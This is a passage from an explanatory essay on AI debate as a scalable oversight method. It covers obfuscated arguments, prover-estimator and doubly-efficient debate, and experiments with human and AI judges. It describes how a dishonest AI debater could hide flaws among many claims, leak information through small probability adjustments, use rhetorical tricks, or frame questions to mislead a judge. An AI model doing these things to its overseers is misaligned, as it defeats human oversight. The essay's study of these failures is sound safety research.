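The diplomat's intuition is also harder to trust than the physicist's. A physicist has tried the energy method on many problems that had answers, while the diplomat has seen only a few comparable treaties and has never seen the outcome of a choice that a government didn't make. The diplomat's intuition may still be right, but neither a step-by-step argument nor a long record of successes supports it. How to weigh added safety against a lost lead is a separate question, because it depends on what the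 minister wants.

### An obfuscated case for the treaty

Even the claim about inspectors allows obfuscation. Suppose Alice falsely says that the rival couldn't hide a training run at ten times the limit. Both debaters have learned from a long record of concealment that a state in the rival's position nearly always finds a way, but neither knows how this rival would do it.

Alice first says that the rival couldn't hide the run inside its declared data centres, and couldn't hide it anywhere else. She splits the first claim into two: the rival couldn't disguise the power consumption, and couldn't break the run into small jobs that each look legal. She splits the second into a claim about secret sites at home and another about rented computers abroad. After six rounds she has 64 possible routes and says that all of them are closed. In fact one is open. Bob can say only that one of them is probably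 open. The judge checks whether a particular foreign company could supply the computing power unnoticed, and finds that it couldn't.

Now suppose that the inspections would work and that all 64 routes are closed. Alice makes the same argument and Bob gives the same reply, this time dishonestly. A judge who begins undecided between the two situations checks six routes at random and finds them all closed. If one route were open, six random checks would still miss it with probability 58/64, so the judge's probability that a route is open should fall only from 50% to about 47.5%.

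For ratification or the race, the judge often couldn't make even these checks.

### Prover-estimator debate

Under the older rules, Bob loses if he can't find Alice's mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reverse the burden. Bob has only to say how likely each of Alice's claims is, and Alice has to find something wrong with his probabilities. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

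1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the last two steps on that subclaim until they reach a claim small enough for a human judge to answer.

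The more closely Bob's opening probability agrees with Alice's answer, the larger her first reward. Each later round compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. Alice gains in proportion to the gap if the two differ in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction. The last round uses the human's answer for the comparison. Bob always receives the negative of Alice's reward.

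Soundness is the guarantee that Alice can't gain by giving false answers, on average over many questions. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the new rules don't require the reviewer to locate them.

Suppose Alice's false claim rests on eight subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so each is 7/8 likely to be true and the main claim is certainly false. These estimates are consistent with one another. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 7/8 is too low. If the judge then answers it, she gains 1/8 seven times out of eight and loses 7/8 the other time. Her average gain is

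7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

The general proof shows that for any Alice, some Bob can hold her to roughly this standard without much more computing power than she has. But the computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in a round. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 16.8 million for eight.

The proof also builds Bob by a procedure that consults the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

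A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. A government that set one company's best system against a weaker rival would therefore lose the theory's guarantee.

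### What makes an argument stable

The other guarantee, completeness, is that an honest Alice can win. It requires that Alice know the right answer to every subclaim she uses and that her argument be stable. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. When ρ is small, doubts about the subclaims don't add up to much doubt about the conclusion.

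For example, suppose we conclude that a drug works if most of nine studies support it, and six do. At least two of the six would have to be flawed to overturn the conclusion. Bob could say that exactly two are flawed, without knowing which, and give each a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The conclusion would then certainly be wrong, so ρ is 3. If the conclusion instead needs all nine studies, Bob can say that just one is flawed and give each only a one-in-nine chance of being wrong, so ρ is 9.

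Stability matters because Bob might also lie. To deny a true conclusion without contradicting himself, he has to spread false doubt over the subclaims. In the six-of-nine example, his largest error on any subclaim is at least a third of the error he started with. The protocol triples the stakes each round, so he can't save more by his first lie than he loses later. At some point he either switches to the truth, contradicting what he said before, or reaches the human judge. With d rounds of splitting, the honest Alice's average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

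The same quantity determines how many debates training needs. If Bob challenges one of nine claims at random in each of four rounds, it takes about 9⁴ = 6,561 debates to catch a single hidden flaw. With ρ = 3, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of 3⁴ = 81 debates.

### A case that turns on small differences

The treaty calculation gave a product of 7.2, and anything above 6 favoured joining. If all four numbers were 5% lower, the product would be about 5.9 and the advice would reverse. Alice might therefore argue for joining by claiming that each of the four numbers meets a minimum, such as 80% for the detection probability. Suppose each of these claims depends on four smaller ones, all 16 smaller claims are true, and the organisers have set ρ at 2.

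With two rounds of splitting, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/2³, or 1/8. But this argument is less stable than the rules are designed for, since one false claim out of four is enough to make each step fail. Bob can say that joining is certainly wrong because exactly one of the 16 claims is false, and give each claim a 15/16 chance of being true. His estimates are consistent in every round. When the judge confirms the final claim, Bob is off by only 1/16, so Alice earns 1/16.

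That is half of what she should have earned, and about the most that an Alice who is wrong half the time could earn under the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded. By that measure, training would appear to have failed if Alice told the truth about fragile cases like this one. Setting ρ at 4 would make her argument acceptable, but it would reduce the guaranteed reward to 1/64, and the organisers would have to run many more debates to detect a reward that small.

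Under the rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice would lose for relying on such a fragile argument. The same paper proves that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking people questions needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to check an argument with d levels. Avoiding this limit the way the classical theory of interactive proofs does would require reading the "code" behind a person's judgement, which the paper describes as implausible.

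The protocol therefore protects a government from an adviser who hides a flaw among many plausible claims, but it also rejects some sound advice. Rejecting advice to join the treaty doesn't mean the government should stay out, since the case for staying out may be just as fragile. A minister probably wants help most on close decisions, and the protocol may give no answer on those.

Alice could make her argument more stable by finding independent evidence for each claim. If an argument has 30 steps that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all 30 are right is about 4%. If Alice supports each step with five independent pieces of evidence, each 90% reliable, and goes with the majority, each step becomes about 99.1% reliable and the whole argument about 77%. But if all five pieces come from the same source, the whole argument is still only about 4% reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues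 stress that their protocol doesn't check independence, and that when Alice uses this voting technique, both safety and usefulness depend on that independence.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, in 2024. Alice has to write out every step of her argument, so she can't leave a flaw in a part that nobody has expanded. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version for uncertain human judgements. Alice states a probability for the result of each step, and a random number that neither debater controls then fixes the result. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks she has misreported the probability, and the judge samples human opinion on that step alone.

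The name refers to the limited work required of both the debaters and the human judge. An honest debater needs about as much computing power as it takes to solve the problem directly, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. However, the argument has to be short enough to write out in full. Alice could write out an argument covering 64 ways to hide a training run, but perhaps not one covering every sequence of events that might lead a rival to race. Writing everything out also doesn't help with an intuition that has no steps.

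Holland and colleagues raise a separate problem that remains even if the verdict is correct. Alice's probabilities only have to be accurate to within a small tolerance, so she can adjust each one slightly and still win. These adjustments can reveal information about an unrelated matter, and Holland and colleagues show that the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. More generally, a debater can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. A debater who argues honestly for joining the treaty could repeatedly cite facts that make the rival look trustworthy, and so influence the minister's next decision too.

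### How much the new protocol changes

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made what they describe as the first full attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The larger models showed no clear improvement either, and in a sample debate the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

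Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not just on scale. But they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations. They don't think the result refutes the theory, and their debates were too shallow to test obfuscation.

The method would be hard to apply to strategic advice. Its estimator learned from subclaims that a stronger model had labeled true or false. A stronger model can label claims about a passage it can read, but nobody can reliably label claims about what a rival would have done.

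Barnes had already questioned the protocol's practical importance in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The mathematics impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the title "Avoiding Obfuscation" a bit misleading. She argued that it was already possible to reject everything that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty had always been accepting long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. She said the new protocol still didn't solve the examples she had given in 2020.

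Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes to explain. He thought most people who knew about the problem would not have realised that it threatened only completeness, and that the result should change their minds significantly. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

Barnes also said that the stability condition, as defined in 2025, ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the corrected definition, an argument that needs all q of its claims has ρ = q, so the protocol can accept it but loses the efficiency that made it attractive.

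The participants largely agreed on what to do next. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. Barnes also wanted a demanding standard of success, such as getting the right answer very reliably rather than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving said experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation.

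Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem and the judge can't. The judge has to decide whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue from a sense of what mathematicians find natural. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there. It is no clearer for the claim that the rival would have raced. A debater would also have to argue from a sense of what is natural, and nobody could check the answer afterwards.

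## Experiments in which researchers hold the answer and human judges do not

It takes an experiment, not a proof, to show whether a person who reads two opposing arguments will side with the true one. Researchers need questions whose answers they know and judges who can't answer those questions alone. The early studies took their questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice set about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People can usually answer a question if they have read the story, but mostly have to guess if they haven't. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped its human passengers. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

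### Short debates that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to consult the story. In different rounds they saw the story alone, with the extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments.

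The extracts improved workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments added. The arguments did influence workers, who were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about the same length.

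The writers had not replied to each other, so the next experiment added rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers rebutted each argument, and 16 judges who had done well in a trial round had up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining if they were less than 75% sure, judges answered wrongly about 13% of the time with or without a debate.

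These results are evidence against very short debates more than against debate in general. The judges could skim the story, so they didn't need the debaters much, and nobody could rebut a lie in the final statement.

### Hiding the story

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap between an expert and a layperson. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote the story, and the software highlighted verbatim quotes so the judge knew they were genuine.

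Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. On average the judges had seen only 3.5% of the story when they decided a debate.

Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters, yet their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone consultant can support a claim only with more evidence. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate would have a strong incentive to quote.

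The debates also differed from the earlier ones in length and in letting judges ask questions. All three changes came at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The questions were probably not the main cause, since a later study found that judges did equally well whether or not they could ask any.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. Consultancy did well partly because GPT-4 was bad at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

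### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced better AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A debater based on GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges, who couldn't read the story, were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate batch, people who saw only a question and its two answers were right 60% of the time. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with only the question and answers.

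Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters from four language models, ran a tournament and rated each debater by how often it won, a method that requires no answer key. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge picked the right answer. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

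This is some of the best evidence for the honest equilibrium because it suggests that better arguing helps the true side more than the false side, but most of it comes from AI judges. When Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters with human judges, the judges were less accurate than they were with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. Their accuracy was about the same with both weaker debaters, even though AI judges had rated the two far apart, so people and models may find different things persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained a debater to win.

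### What the quotations contributed

In Khan's experiment, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates without quotations, it was less accurate, because debaters arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied most on the quotations.

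A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story. In the debate about the alien ship, both sides quoted the ship's statement that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One side took this as proof that the ship serves its masters, and the other argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The ship says elsewhere that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers, which counts against the bounty hunter reading. Quotation therefore works best when the debater with the right answer can find the passage that exposes a misleading quotation. In two-thirds of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong, that debater had chosen poor quotations.

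Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They point out that without such evidence, a debater could invent another version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

They had also tried debate without any hidden text. GPT-4 argued both sides of questions from ten standard tests in front of a GPT-4 judge, and on nine of the ten, debate did worse than a single model answering directly. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also gained nothing from GPT-4's debates. Unlike a judge who hasn't read the story, a judge that already knows something about the subject can ignore the debate. The judges were all AI models, so these trials didn't show how people would do as judges.

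The experiments also left open how debate works on people who have already made up their minds. Fiction was convenient because judges have no opinions about a story they haven't read. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. A minister deciding on a treaty will rarely start that close to 50%. Michael and colleagues say they did not test judges with strong prior views, and that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions.

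### Ten technical topics and no hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested people on facts about the real world, with no hidden text and no quotation checker. Their October 2026 study had 507 participants across five experiments and covered ten scientific and technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for them.

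Each judge first said which of two general claims was true, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. These answers separated judges who started with the correct general belief from those who started with the wrong one, a method adapted from Salman Rahman and colleagues' 2025 study of controversial claims. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and chose again. Judges were told not to look anything up.

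In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for research and gave up when supersonic travel proved unworkable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could settle the matter from memory, but other judges had to decide which debater sounded more believable.

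Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain even after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% to 48.8%), but confidence rose more than in any other condition.

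| What the judges did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56.3 | 71.1 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63.5 | 76.1 |

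Only the second row shows a significant rise in accuracy, and the result is still far from reliable oversight. Guessing at random would give 50%, so just over half of the gain only brought the judges up to chance. At 57.6% accuracy, they were still wrong more than two times in five. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 47% to 67%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate improved these judges' answers, but not that they ended up more accurate than chance.

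Judges who began with the wrong general picture improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right. Those who began with the right picture went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, because each group had fewer than 50 people. The judges' prior beliefs were also weak by design. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics because topics people hold strong views on, such as divisive political ones, often have no agreed answer.

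### Related questions and groups of judges

If a debate corrects someone's general understanding of a topic, it should also help them answer questions the debaters never discussed. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly different from the 50.6% on the first question.

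Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% on questions judges had seen debated. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the result is consistent with full transfer or none. Transfer would matter a great deal to a government, since a minister might hear a debate about power meters and then have to decide about secret data centres.

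Combining several judges' votes gave the highest accuracy. Using the answers they had already collected, the researchers put judges of the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant under both voting methods.

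The members of these groups never met, which probably helped. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 61% of the time. In the groups that did talk, the discussion raised average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1 but did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

The judges' confidence was still a useful signal. The 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85 were 75% accurate. A government could choose to act only on debates whose judges were that confident, but it would then have no verdict on most questions, and one in four of the verdicts it used would be wrong.

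### AI judges and conformity

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could teach them little and could talk them out of correct answers.

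The researchers told the models to hold a mistaken general belief so that they would start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed the models both to argue from the assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons. A model that kept its mistaken belief may have been following the first instruction.

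The researchers also formed panels of judges from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some the right general belief and others the wrong one, and let them discuss the debate. Judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right. In panels of three, minority judges with the right belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong belief abandoned an incorrect one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

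When the panels mixed several models and gave each judge a different persona, the pattern reversed. In mixed panels of seven, judges in a correct minority gave in 11.1% of the time, and those in an incorrect minority 27.8%. Since the researchers changed the models and the personas together, it is unclear which change helped. The finding comes from AI panels, and the human groups showed nothing similar. It is still a reason for a government to be cautious about replacing one AI judge with seven copies of it.

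Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves and that no specialists checked them. They also describe the questions as simple in structure, since a judge needs to know a fact but doesn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning. Strategic questions usually require both factual knowledge and long chains of reasoning.

### Looking for the hidden story in the treaty debate

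The strongest results, 84% and 88%, came from debates in which a hidden text contained the answer and the debaters could prove its contents. The four claims in the treaty example differ in how closely they match these conditions.

The claim about inspectors comes closest to the conditions of these experiments. If engineers stage a violation, the exercise will produce thousands of pages of meter readings and inspection reports. Two AI systems could read all of it, the minister could read almost none, and a program could check every quotation. The experiments give reason to expect that debate would help the minister learn what those records show. But a short story contains everything a reader needs to answer the question, while the records cover only the methods of concealment that the engineers thought to try and would omit any that only the rival has thought of.

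On ratification, there is plenty to quote, but no passage contains the answer. A verified quotation can prove that the rival's leader promised to submit the treaty, but the minister wants to know whether the leader will do it. One of the statements in Carro's experiment shows how easily a question about what someone has said can be confused with one about what will happen. It seems to ask how many quantum computers will be operating by 2030, but the true statement is only that the consulting firm McKinsey estimates 2,000 to 5,000, so the judge had to work out what McKinsey had already published. Some of the best evidence on ratification, such as a veteran diplomat's intuition, may not be quotable, and Michael and colleagues leave testing debate on such knowledge to future work.

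Debaters arguing over whether the rival would have raced without the treaty could quote real budgets and chip orders, and each could build a consistent account of a world without it. Khan and colleagues described a very similar danger, that a debater could invent another version of the story. In their experiment, the honest debater could rebut an invention by quoting the real text. No such text exists for a world without the treaty, so two debaters can quote accurately and still give incompatible accounts.

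When the question is whether the added safety is worth the lost lead, the minister also knows things about the government's priorities that the debaters don't. Michael and colleagues expect that when people bring their own questions to a debate, the debaters will sometimes have to ask about the judge's situation and values to settle what the question means. They warn that a debater could use this to talk the judge into a framing that works against the judge's interests. A quotation from the government's published strategy would show what the government has said it values, but not how many months of lead it should give up.

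### What an accuracy score leaves out

Researchers' choice of questions widens the gap. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every careful reader had agreed. This makes sense for scoring verdicts, but it removes the questions most like a strategic dispute. When Parrish and colleagues reread a sample of their own debates, they found that the writer with the wrong answer was at a clear disadvantage on factual questions. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides looked about equally convincing, and both answers could be partly right.

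Even after the filtering, the debaters in Michael's study rated about one question in ten as completely ambiguous. On those questions, the judge had to guess which answer the question's writer intended, whereas a strategic question about a treaty has no intended answer.

Accuracy on single questions is also a poor guide to the reliability of a recommendation that depends on several of them. The advice to join rests on three factual claims as well as a value judgement. If a judge is right 88% of the time on each claim and the mistakes are independent, the judge will get all three right about 68% of the time. At 57.6% per claim, that falls to about 19%. The true figures are probably lower, because accuracy on stories and technical facts may not carry over to forecasts and counterfactuals.

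Accuracy scores also count all mistakes equally. Wrongly doubting the inspectors lowers a judge's score as much as wrongly trusting them, but the first mistake might lead the government to reject a useful treaty, while the second might let the rival pull ahead undetected. Every judge in these experiments also chose between two answers, one of which the researchers had marked as right. A minister who hears a debate between joining and staying out may correctly prefer joining and still miss a better option, such as a treaty with a lower limit and more inspections, because neither debater was assigned to propose it.

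## Experiments on how easily judges are swayed

Judges may respond to a debater's rhetoric as well as to the evidence. To measure this, researchers need debates in which the rhetoric changes but the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University built such debates from detective stories, which have several plausible suspects and a known culprit.

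### Rhetoric in a detective story

Two AI debaters worked from the same story. One accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and the rules barred both from inventing facts. Each debater described the case, made its accusation and then rebutted its opponent. A person who hadn't read the story then chose between the suspects and earned an extra $0.50 for choosing correctly.

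The researchers generated one plain debate for each of four stories, plus 64 altered versions in which one side used a rhetorical trick. The side using the trick accused the culprit in half of the altered versions and the innocent suspect in the other half.

| Trick | What the debater did | Shift toward that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Arranged facts so that an early impression would stick | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
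| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an additional reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The 369 participants each judged one debate. Across all four tricks, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used one (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debate that would otherwise have split the judges evenly would therefore split them about 59 to 41 in favor of that side. Moving the trick from one side to the other would change the result by twice as much, about 17 points. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, since only about a fifth of the judges saw each one.

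The researchers showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge switched to the side using the trick and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

The opponent's speeches also stayed the same as in the plain version, so no opponent pointed out an added fallacy or explained that the jargon meant nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side can respond, but their experiment doesn't show how much of the shift would remain after a good reply. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason that might deserve some weight.

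Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, the same side always spoke first in each story, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of the speakers, which would separate the two explanations.

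Across both orders, the judges were right only about 52% of the time. When the evidence favors the true side so slightly, a small rhetorical trick can matter a lot. If a trick used by the false side has the same effect on the odds in every debate, one that lowers the true side's win rate from 88% to about 84% would also lower it from 60% to about 51%, which is close to chance. A debate about a rival's intentions is likely to be closer to the 60% case.

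Only 30% of judges could identify which side had used a rhetorical trick. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. The researchers asked judges to identify the side after the verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### Judges who begin with a view

Liu's participants had no prior view of the suspects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose judges for their existing beliefs. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. They questioned two AI debaters in some sessions and a single consultant in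 others.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate was about the same for sceptics (7.0 points) and judges with mainstream views (6.9 points).

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream judges and 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the sceptics' result was not statistically significant. The difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept their answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

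This is encouraging for an official who comes to a debate with an opinion. But the two groups began almost equally accurate, at 64.2% and 62.0%, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would misjudge a particular claim. A minister's distrust of a rival is much more directly related to the question of whether the rival would have raced without the treaty. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

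A judge's confidence made more difference than their general outlook. After a debate, 61.5% of judges who began with a wrong answer and low confidence changed to the right one, compared with 33.3% of those who began wrong and highly confident. Debate may therefore help least when a minister is sure of something false.

The judges were still overconfident after the debates, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Debate was clearly better, but its score was only slightly better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%.

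### Checking an answer already given

An official may also have seen an AI system's recommendation before the debate begins and know that the system is usually right. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem, with questions from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

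In the larger experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, this research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong.

Their explanations suggest that this happened because many participants took a failure to find evidence against the answer as support for it. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

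That reasoning is sound only if the search would probably have found any contradiction that existed. A better search might have found one for a question about surgery, but no search can uncover what a rival would have done without a treaty. A minister who reasons as these freelancers did could become more certain about that counterfactual with every briefing, however little they contained.

In the other experiment, which came closer to debate, 192 participants chatted with an AI model before answering. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate without replies. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted its answers would have done at least as well.

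Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but a government most needs a debate in those cases. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the shorter version of the paper, adds that the researchers know of no public test in which human judges supervising a frontier model did better with an oversight method than with a consultant that chose its own answer. The gains in Rahman's experiment were relative to a consultant that had to defend a randomly chosen answer.

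### Persuasion without an opponent

Opinions shift much more in experiments where nobody argues back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems, ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, as persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a neutral chat, the elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

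AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more.

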